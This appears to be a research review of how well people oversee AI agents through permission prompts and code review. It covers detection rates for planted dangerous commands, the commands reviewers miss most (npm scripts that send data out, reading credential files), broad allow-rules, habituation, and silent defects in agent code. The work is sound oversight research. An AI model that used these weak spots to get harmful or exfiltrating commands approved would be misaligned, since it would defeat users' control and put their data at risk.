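Some refusals are lucky, so recognizing what is wrong has to be measured separately. Someone who refused one prompt in five at random would "catch" 20% of harmful actions. A trial can ask people for their reasons and count only the refusals with a correct one, which gives a lower but more meaningful detection rate. The reason also matters at a real permission prompt, where a user who objects only that a script is too long may get a shorter script that deletes the same folder. Asking for a reason after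 every answer will probably make people read more carefully than usual, so it's better to ask at the end or only after refusals.

### Designing a planted-harm trial

Airports already plant fake threats in screeners' real work. Becker and colleagues describe how Threat Image Projection software adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. Screeners learn that the item was fake once they have spotted it, and those with poor scores have to take more training. Researchers can plant harmful commands among an agent's requests in a similar way, but how they do so will strongly affect the detection rate they find.

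Participants who know what the trial is testing will probably look harder for harmful actions and refuse more readily, which inflates the detection rate. Evans and colleagues had the radiologists' consent but didn't tell them which cases were planted, and no radiologist in the clinic reported recognising one. Keeping participants unaware is harder in a short session, because the first planted harm they catch may reveal the trial's purpose. Researchers could plant one harmful action per person, but each participant would then supply only one hit or miss. With 100 participants, the margin of error on the detection rate could be about ten percentage points in either direction.

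Testing detection at a realistic rate of harm takes many prompts. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, researchers need 100,000 prompts to collect 100 harmful cases. They can make harm much more common to save time, but the low-prevalence effect suggests that people will then catch a larger share of it than they would in ordinary use. Planting targets can also teach people what to look for. Becker and colleagues had students search for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary displays. Mixing in 50 extra displays that contained a T, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, students improved mainly at finding whichever kind the researchers had planted more often. A trial full of planted `rm` commands might make people better at spotting deletions but be a poor test of whether they would notice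 a leaked password.

The planted harms should be about as hard to see as real ones. A trial that uses only `rm -rf ~` will overestimate detection, while one that hides the harm in a compiled program mostly tests whether the prompt shows enough information. Gan and Gan note that planted errors measure detection only of the kinds of error planted, so it makes sense to report results separately for harm that is visible in the command and harm that can be recognized only with knowledge of the project. Participants working on an unfamiliar project will do worse at the second kind than the project's owner might, because they can't know, for example, that the test database is also the live one.

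Low stakes and being observed could bias the result in opposite directions. Participants lose nothing if an agent wipes a practice folder, so they may approve actions carelessly, especially if the researchers pay a fixed sum for finishing. They may also be more careful than usual because someone is watching. Paying them for each harm they catch would not by itself restore realistic caution. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that rewards reduced the low-prevalence effect, though prevalence influenced how people searched more than reward did.

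To count false alarms, researchers need harmless actions that someone might plausibly refuse. If every harmless prompt merely lists a folder, almost nobody will refuse one, and d′ will be inflated. Including commands such as `rm -rf build` makes the test fairer. The trial also needs enough harmless cases to estimate d′ precisely. In Gan and Gan's example, 100 harmful and 100 harmless cases give d′ a standard error of about 0.25, and increasing the harmless cases to 400 reduces it to 0.16. In small trials, someone may also catch every harmful action or raise no false alarms, and z is infinite at rates of 0 and 1. Caruso and colleagues therefore move such rates slightly away from 0 and 1, so that 10 hits out of 10 count as 95%.

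Finally, researchers must decide who counts as a user. Professional programmers know what a tilde means in a delete command, but many people who now use agents don't, so a trial that recruits only programmers will probably overestimate how many harmful actions a typical user notices. Some participants would also usually turn off permission prompts, so a trial that makes them answer every prompt measures care they don't take in normal use.

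Researchers can also change the population when they clean the data after the trial. Dewis and colleagues excluded four people who had answered more than five searches in under a quarter of a second each, which is a sensible way to remove participants who weren't really doing the task. In a trial of permission prompts, the same rule would remove people who approve without reading, and so hide one of the main ways oversight can fail.

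## How often users catch dangerous commands in permission prompts

In the August 2026 article announcing Claude Code's new default, Anthropic also reported a trial of whether users catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

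According to Anthropic, 143 of the 1,053 testers refused the dangerous command, a detection rate of 13.6% (95% confidence interval 11.6% to 15.8%). Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

### Weighing the trial

The design avoids two common problems with planted harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, so they had no special reason to look for danger. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so nobody could learn from an earlier one.

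The trial tested each person on only one command, though, so it can't distinguish careful people from careless ones. The 13.6% rate could mean that about a seventh of the testers read every prompt, or that everyone notices danger occasionally. Users therefore can't infer their own odds of catching a dangerous command from this rate. In an earlier engineering article, Anthropic wrote that its automated checker was "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully.

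Anthropic's article doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so their ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones (their sensitivity, or d′) is unknown. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of prompts in ordinary work. If the testers refused harmless prompts at that rate, their d′ was about 0.8, which is poor. If they refused only 0.5%, their d′ was about 1.5, and more of the problem was a reluctance to refuse any prompt.

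Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, refusing about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may well explain the drop, but each tester saw the dangerous command only once, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who approve without reading get through prompts faster and are more likely to reach the fiftieth. Part of the drop could therefore come from differences between testers, unless the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random and nearly everyone reached 50 prompts. The article doesn't report whether those conditions were met, or how many testers were in each group.

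The testers had no files of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than a programmer working on a live project, though being watched probably had the opposite effect. Low stakes can hardly explain the whole result, because people with just as little to lose caught far more in a browser game and in two experiments with simulated agents, described below. How much the testers knew about commands is also unclear. Anthropic's text describes them as professional testers, but a chart caption that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes describes them as paid developers.

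Anthropic was arguing for a product change, and a low human detection rate helped its case. The article doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't check how clear the danger was. But an outside vendor collected the responses, and the article gives the raw counts. If the commands were even roughly as clearly dangerous as Anthropic says, a modest bias in choosing them would not reduce a good detection rate to 13.6%.

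### What users approve, and what they never see

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary Claude Code use, up from 93% in Anthropic's engineering article, so the share they refuse has more than halved. The rise could have several causes, including better models and a different mix of users, and neither figure measures how often users miss dangerous commands. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they don't agree to everything.

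Permission settings matter more here because they determine which commands a person sees. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Many of these rules are very broad. For example, `python:*` lets an agent run any Python program, which can do almost anything, including deleting files or sending them to a stranger. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow every shell command and another 43% have rules like `python:*`, but it is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules.

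UpGuard, a security company, found such rules less often when it examined Claude Code settings files. About 14.5% of the files allowed any Python program, 14.4% allowed any program run with Node.js, which executes JavaScript, and 2.6% allowed the agent to open a shell and run any command. Another common rule, in 29% of the files, allowed `find`, which searches for files but can also run a command on every file it finds.

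A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. If a quarter of dangerous commands came up in sessions without prompts, and users caught 13.6% of the rest, they would catch about 10% overall. This figure is only illustrative, because people may bypass prompts mostly where an agent can do little damage.

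### A browser game with 409,000 decisions

Players of a browser game did much better than Anthropic's testers. The game, introduced in scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, gives players 60 seconds to approve or refuse a coding agent's commands. They lose points for approving a dangerous command or refusing a safe one, and the game freezes for a couple of seconds after a mistake.

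scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covers more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. The average player missed about a third of the threats. With about ten decisions in a play, of which some 34% concerned threats, a typical player faced only three or four. About 35% of players caught every one, but only 21% did so while refusing no more than one in five safe commands. At the other extreme, 7% approved everything.

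The miss rate depended heavily on the type of command:

| Type of command | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | `rm -rf /`, which deletes everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the machine | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out, or running untrusted code | Contacting an unknown web address | 33.4% |
| Reaching outside the project | `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which displays the keys to an Amazon cloud account | 35.0% |

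Players were best at spotting destructive commands and were roughly three times as likely to miss a theft as a destructive command. This may be because `rm -rf` is notorious among programmers, while a command that displays a file looks like ordinary work.

The threat that players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. Programmers often type commands like this, but the words after `npm run` are only a label for a script listed in the project's settings file. In the game, the script analysed the project and then sent the results to an outside web address. A log just above the prompt displayed the script, so players could see the transfer there. Some players may have read the log and decided that sending out build statistics was acceptable, but the game's other `npm run` threats produced similar results. Players missed the three of them 52.5% of the time, compared with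 28.4% for other threats of the same type.

Players also refused many harmless commands. They blocked 45% of requests to run `rm -rf dist/`, which deletes compiled files before a new build, 43% of requests to free a network port, and 59% of requests to point the project at a company's internal package server. So the high detection rate for destructive commands came partly from refusing commands that looked like deletions.

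Some commands had no right answer. Players split almost evenly over `cat ~/.zshrc`, which displays a file of personal terminal settings. Some programmers keep passwords in that file, so whether the command risks a leak depends on the user.

The game isn't a controlled study. Players chose to take part, many after seeing it on the programming forum Hacker News, and anyone who played twice had already seen some of the threats. A few people submitted invented scores, including one who claimed to have reviewed 465 commands in a minute. The absolute miss rates therefore don't apply to ordinary work. The differences between commands are more reliable, because players judged all of them under the same rules and time pressure.

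### Why people missed a third in one test and six in seven in another

The gap between the two results is wider than it first appears, because Anthropic's testers faced clearly dangerous commands, while some of the game's threats were recognisable only from the log. Players missed about one in nine of the obviously destructive commands. Both results can be right, because the tests differed in how common the danger was, whether people expected it, and what else they were doing.

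Threats made up about a third of the commands in the game, but Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session. The low-prevalence effect predicts more misses when targets are rare, and Fleck and Mitroff's search experiment gives a rough idea of how many more. If a drop in prevalence shifted the players' criterion as much as it shifted in that experiment between 50% and 2%, a detection rate of 66% would fall to about 35%. That would be a large part of the gap, but 35% is still far above 13.6%. (People searching pictures for tools may of course differ from people reading commands.)

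Players also knew that the agent might be dangerous, since the game was about looking for danger, whereas Anthropic's testers thought they were in a coding study. Detection was also very low in another experiment where people had no particular reason for suspicion. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did tasks such as choosing a job candidate with the help of an agent that an attacker had secretly compromised. With only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed anything odd. Even when an alert interrupted the work and required a response, only 25% did. These weren't permission prompts, and many of the attacks were harder to see than a dangerous command, so the similarity to 13.6% is partly a coincidence.

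The players only had to judge commands, while Anthropic's testers also had coding work to finish and had to answer each prompt before they could continue. A participant in the experiment by Li and colleagues said they hadn't noticed any risk alerts because they were focused on solving problems. People using agents normally have work to finish too, so Anthropic's trial is more realistic than the game in this respect.

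Two independent experiments with simulated agents fall between these results, though neither repeats Anthropic's design of hiding one dangerous command in a long session.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. The 20 who saw an ordinary prompt, with a short description of the action, approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 92% of the safe ones. They took a median of 16 seconds per decision, so they weren't just clicking through. Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless on their own. In one, the agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, but the prompt doesn't show that the file contains data the user said to withhold. Another group, which also saw the user's original instructions and a full log, approved 33% of the unsafe requests.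 The groups were small and Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the analysis, but the result suggests that many misses come from missing information rather than carelessness.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with people who don't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action approved 40% of the overreaching ones. The rate varied from 88% for phoning the airport to confirm a flight to 21% for announcing publicly that the user was travelling. Many people would welcome the phone call, so some of these approvals were probably deliberate, and 40% overstates how much harm the participants missed.

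| Test | Share of actions that were harmful or out of bounds | What people were doing | Share of those actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | Coding, unaware of the purpose | 86% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 50% | Reviewing an agent's requests | 55% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | Supervising an assistant's day | 40% |
| scalex.dev game | 34% | Looking for dangerous commands against the clock | About 34% |

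People approved the most when harm was rare and they were busy with something else. Those conditions are also the most common in practice, so the detection rate for clear dangers in ordinary work is probably closer to Anthropic's figure than to the game's. But an attentive programmer protecting their own files could easily have a rate a few times higher than 13.6%.

### What developers say about their own habits

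Surveys can show how carefully users say they review different actions, but not how often they catch dangerous ones. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. About 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or to outside services.

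Developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A code reviewer reads finished changes and can come back to them later, while someone answering a permission prompt has to predict, in the middle of other work, what a command will do. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes did report more care with four types of action, including destructive commands, so the habits aren't completely separate.

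Awareness of the dangers was not associated with more care either. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers who approve freely may run into more problems, and those who know the risks may be more honest about their own shortcuts, so the result does not show that learning about incidents makes people careless. But it casts doubt on the idea that warning people about incidents will be enough.

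These results depend on what people were willing to report. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible, as Wu and colleagues point out, so the 64% isn't a rate of mistakes. The researchers also removed 251 responses that were completed too fast. This was probably necessary to keep out bots and careless answers, but it may also have removed some of the developers who click through permission prompts.

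Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 107 others about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. These figures are self-reported, and reading carefully doesn't guarantee recognising a threat. Nearly all respondents (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. Read-only access feels safe because it can't destroy anything, but it can expose credentials, as `cat ~/.aws/credentials` does. Players in the browser game missed more than a third of the threats of that type.

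### Habituation to repeated prompts

Habituation means that people respond less to something the more often they encounter it. Each permission prompt looks like the ones before it. Hossain and colleagues cite research in which people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. Wu and colleagues cite a 2015 brain-imaging study that found less habituation when warnings changed in appearance. If the same is true of agents' permission prompts, part of the problem is that the harness displays dangerous and harmless commands in the same box.

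A third of the agent users who responded to Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the goal of working faster.

The fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial is the most direct evidence of habituation, though the comparison may be unreliable because it involves different people. But testers already missed about 83% of dangerous commands early on, before they had seen many prompts, so habituation within a session can't explain most of the misses. Some testers may have arrived with habits from their own work, in which case habituation has a larger role than the trial could detect.

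The browser game is weaker evidence. Players improved over the first few commands and then missed more towards the end, but scalex.dev suggests they may have been rushing to fit in extra commands before time ran out. The game also lasts only a minute, which is very little time to become habituated.

Yan's experiment gives a little evidence that repetition is not the main cause, since showing people fewer prompts did not help. In one group, a model automatically approved eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. These participants still approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% among people who answered all 18 prompts. However, 18 prompts may be too few to habituate anyone, so showing fewer could still help over a full working day.

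### Complacency about reliable agents

Complacency is a different explanation, in which people check an automated system too little because it has usually been right. Unlike habituation, which depends on how many similar prompts a person has seen, complacency depends on what they believe about the agent, so changing the look of the prompt wouldn't cure it. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people monitor automation even less closely when they are busy with other tasks.

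Some survey evidence and usage data suggest that people give agents more freedom as they come to trust them or gain experience with them. In Salerno and colleagues' study, 57% of respondents were more willing to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its maker, and two interviewees said they granted more as they gained experience with an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

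A sense of control might have a similar effect to trust. Yan had another group write their own standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about. That rate is partly a selection effect, because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and their rules blocked the action without a prompt. But even counting those blocks, the group stopped only 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% in the group that was asked about every action. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The experiment didn't test that explanation, and participants rated their control about equally high in every group.

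It is hard to say how much of this behaviour is complacency, because trusting a reliable agent can be reasonable. At the 16 seconds per decision that Hossain and colleagues measured, 200 prompts would take nearly an hour of a user's day. If only one prompt in many thousands is harmful and the user has good backups, reading them all would be a poor use of that hour. People are complacent only if they check less than the risk justifies, and judging that requires knowing how often agents propose harmful actions in ordinary work and how bad those actions are.

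Experienced users also keep supervising. Anthropic found that people with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns (the work between one user message and the next), while more experienced users interrupted in around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

Most interruptions seem to have purposes other than preventing harm. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for interruptions, the most common were that the user was supplying missing technical context or corrections (32%) and that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task, and only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interrupting can save a project that is going in the wrong direction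 over several minutes, but it is much less useful against a deletion that finishes in a second.

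## How often users catch errors in work that looks right

People reviewing finished work miss many silent defects, which are errors that set off no warning and pass the checks provided. They miss them even though they can read the work, run it and take their time, while someone answering a permission prompt has to judge an action before it runs, often from a single line of text.

### Silent defects in code that passes its tests

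In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people build six small Python functions with a coding agent. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could then read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and ask the agent questions. Each function had to pass hidden tests before they could submit it, and they knew these tests covered only basic functionality.

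Participants worked through two rounds of three tasks each, and the researchers controlled what the agent produced. In each round, the agent's first version was correct in one task, had a silent defect in another, and visibly failed the tests in the third. After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had really performed.

Of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, users fixed 28 (39%). They recognised four more but failed to fix them, so the detection rate was 45%. The share fixed rose from 28% in the first round (10 of 36) to 51% in the second (18 of 35). It also ranged from 1 in 12 for the hardest defect to 9 in 12 for the easiest, so a different choice of defects could have produced a very different average.

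Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where a defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 for defects they had fixed and 4.12 for those they hadn't. Seeing their first-round results did not noticeably improve how well their confidence matched their performance.

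Time spent on a task was a better guide to whether participants dealt with the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they did and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time probably went into repairs, so the gap doesn't show that five more minutes of review would have caught the rest. Participants also spent 62% of their time not typing on the successful tasks, compared with 43% on the others, which would make sense if they were reading and thinking.

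### A missing refund and the test that exposes it

One of the six functions adds up what each member of a club owes, using a list of approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. A refund should reduce the total, while a cancelled charge should not count at all. The agent's code treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them. With invented amounts, three possible tests would give these results:

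| Test | Correct total | Total from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| A $40 charge | $40 | $40 |
| A $40 charge and a cancelled $15 charge | $40 | $40 |
| A $40 charge and a $40 refund | $0 | $40 |

Only the third test exposes the defect. The second is sensible, but it shows only that the code handles cancellations. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check the code" might not reveal the problem either. A participant could also find the defect by reading the code and noticing that nothing subtracts the refund.

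Nine of 12 participants fixed this defect. Only 1 of 12 fixed the defect in a function that merges overlapping classes held in the same room. The code used `<=` (less than or equal to) where it needed `<` (less than), so it merged a class ending at 10:00 with the next one starting at 10:00. To expose this, a participant had to test two classes where one starts exactly when the other ends. Average confidence on this task was still 4.08 out of 5.

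### Three ways a review can fail

A reviewer can fail to look, look without testing the right thing, or see the evidence and misread it. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in all 71 cases, and their counts can be grouped this way:

| What happened | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the required tests alone | 3 | 3 |
| Checked further, but in ways that did not expose the defect | 17 | 11 |
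| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 4 | 1 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 2 | 2 |
| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 |

Only 6 of the 43 unfixed defects were missed because participants didn't look at them. Failing to look is probably more common in ordinary work, since these participants were in a laboratory, wearing glasses that recorded where they looked. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who said they had difficulty reviewing agents' code. One shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

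In 28 cases, by far the most common failure, participants checked the work but didn't test for the actual problem. In 23 of these, the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning an existing example. In the other five, participants tested for a plausible but different problem.

Users also miss errors outside programming. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company used a web-browsing agent for several tasks. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

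In a second study, participants reviewed the agent's finished answers. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still copy the wrong price, so the reviewer has to check the price itself. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The displays came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

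Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface around the list and tested it with 12 people. The interface helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

Misreading the evidence was rare in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, partly because few participants got far enough to have any. Such misreading is easier to study when everything a reviewer needs is already on the screen. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers a series of functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and asked whether each assertion was correct. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a result doesn't meet a stated condition.

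Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. If a rejection counts as flagging an error, their detection rate was 49% and their false-alarm rate was 26%, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. They could barely tell correct assertions from incorrect ones, even though half were incorrect and judging them was the whole task. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

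In one case, 90% of the programmers who saw an incorrect assertion failed to catch it. The assertion tested a function that returns the items two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1], so it raises an error. Plain-language explanations of the assertions did not help overall. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were more confident than with no explanation and less accurate than with a complete one.

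This limits how much a reviewer gains by asking the agent to write tests as well as code, because a test can show whether the code is right only if someone can tell that the test is right.

### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Dissanayake and colleagues used the visible failures to test whether catching an obvious mistake makes people check the agent's later work more carefully. Overall it didn't, as participants fixed about 39% of silent defects whether the visible failure in that round came before or after the defect.

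Timing seemed to matter, though. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when they did one task with correct code in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure prompts people to look harder, and that a single success may be enough to end that extra care.

The evidence for such rapid fading is weak. Only six people had a correct task in between, and the two groups faced different mixes of tasks, although the difference remained after adjusting for difficulty. If participants had only lost their extra alertness, their rate should have returned to about 39%, the rate among people who had not yet seen a failure in that round. Instead it was 1 in 11 (9%), so chance or some other difference between the groups probably explains part of the drop.

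If the effect is this brief, occasional obvious mistakes will do little to keep users careful, because an agent that is usually right will produce a long run of good work after each one.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

A person who watches an agent live can stop it before it finishes. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. A typical example is a consent box for sharing the visitor's data that is already ticked.

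The researchers built 16 websites, modelled on popular shopping, social media and video sites, with one dark pattern on each. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, on the other eight by watching a recording of it at work. They could pause the video, let it run to approve what Operator was doing, or skip the rest to object. Nobody told them the study was about manipulation.

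| Dark pattern | Avoided when alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default setting | 33% | 80% |
| Trick question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Average of the other eleven | 90% | 98% |

Supervising raised the avoidance rate for ten of the 16 designs and lowered it for two. The rate for the other four was 100% with or without supervision. Only about eleven people faced each design in each condition, so the rates for individual designs are imprecise.

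Operator itself probably accounted for some of the improvement. When Tang and colleagues ran it earlier without a supervisor, it avoided the eleven designs in the bottom row and stopped to ask the user in the other five. If the recordings showed the same behaviour, participants could avoid those eleven by letting the video play. The five where Operator asked are a better test of human oversight. In those, the average avoidance rate was 54% for supervisors, compared with 33% for people working alone.

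Even this may overstate how much supervisors noticed. Participants often ended a task because Operator had done something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. The researchers counted that as avoiding the dark pattern, even if the participant hadn't seen the pattern. Every website contained a dark pattern, so the experiment can't show how often participants would have stopped harmless work for similar reasons.

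Supervising also narrowed people's attention. Participants reported noticing no manipulative design in 66% of responses when supervising and 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product Operator had selected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." The screen showed Operator's written plan beside the live website, and eight participants described switching between them, often missing actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made its choices. Supervisors therefore avoided more of the manipulation but noticed less of it, so they depend on the agent to stop at the right moments.

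This study tested agents from about early 2025, including Operator and agents running on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their success rates are a poor guide to current agents. *DECEPTICON*, published later in 2025, still reports that every agent it tested was highly susceptible to dark patterns. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, also published later that year, the higher-performing agents were the most vulnerable, because weaker ones often failed to get far enough to be manipulated.

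People and agents also tend to fall for the same deceptive designs. *SusBench* (2025) found that both avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time. A human supervisor adds the least protection against these designs, because the supervisor is likely to overlook what the agent overlooked.

### Insecure code and misplaced confidence

Security flaws are a common kind of silent defect, because insecure code can do everything its user asked for. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues' *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), an early experiment on this, gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model, and the other 14 worked without one.

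Participants with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks. On a database task, 36% of them left the code open to SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input, compared with 7% of those without the assistant. Participants with the assistant also rated their code as more secure, on average, than the other group rated theirs. One participant tested the assistant's code for signing messages and submitted it after the tests passed. The tests checked only whether the code worked, so they missed its security flaw.

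The evidence that the assistant made code less secure was weaker than the paper's title suggests. When Perry and colleagues combined all five tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the difference in security narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The study also used Codex, which is long obsolete.

Later experiments have not confirmed the harm. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), 159 developers built a small web application with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini, or the paid version. Among the applications that worked, average security scores were 1.8, 2.1 and 2.3 out of 5, and the differences were not statistically significant.

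In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers do one task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4o, helped them write code that worked, but no solution was fully secure with or without it. The developers knew the researchers would assess security, yet they acknowledged only eight times without Copilot, and three times with it, that their code was insecure. That difference could easily be due to chance.

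The claim that developers are overconfident has held up better than the claim that AI makes code less secure, but overconfidence isn't specific to AI. The developers studied by Mousavi and colleagues also overrated code they had written without help. With AI, more may depend on the review. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), based on interviews and coding sessions with 15 professional engineers, describes security thinking moving from writing code to reviewing it. Engineers who once prevented flaws while writing code now have to notice them in code that already seems to work.

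### What expertise and training can improve

Programming skill seems to help people find silent defects. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These figures are rough because the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests using agents a lot doesn't by itself teach people to check their work.

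Other results on expertise are mixed. Jost and colleagues found that developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code, but those with security experience did not. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, people who had taken a security class did somewhat better. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that programming experience helped people judge assertions.

Skill may mainly help people choose what to test, which would fit most of these results. An experienced programmer is more likely to know that errors often occur where two time slots meet, and so to test a class that starts exactly when another ends. That knowledge may help less once the programmer is looking at a specific piece of logic, because the remaining work is slow, careful reasoning. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and Dissanayake and colleagues do not break down the three failures by skill.

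Feedback seems to help people avoid misreading the evidence they find. In the second round, after seeing their earlier results, participants did extra checks about as often as before (91% of cases, compared with 92%). But they recognised the defect in 19 of the 20 cases where they had evidence of it, up from 11 of 15. Their checks also became more relevant, though that change could be due to chance.

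Part of the improvement may have come from suspicion rather than skill. One participant who had failed a task in the first round thought there might be "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly in the second. Ordinary users rarely get feedback on the silent defects they miss.

Training could help users catch such errors. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this with 917 programming students in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*. Whenever an AI assistant produced correct code, the system tried to replace it with a version containing a small, realistic bug, which the students had to repair. Students said this gave them useful practice in reviewing code and made them more careful about checking it. But they had been warned to expect mistakes and could see which tests failed, so they were practising how to repair a known bug. The study doesn't show whether they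 would notice a bug in code that passed its tests.

There is the least evidence that skill or feedback helps when users don't look beyond the required tests. Participants relied on those tests alone in three cases in each round, too few to rule out an effect. One explained that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more if the work had been serious. Checking less on low-stakes work can be a sensible use of limited time, as long as the user can tell which work is serious. When a reviewer looks but tests the wrong thing, a colleague or an AI reviewer could suggest a better test, such as a charge followed by an equal refund.

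## Approving plans and effects, and undoing actions

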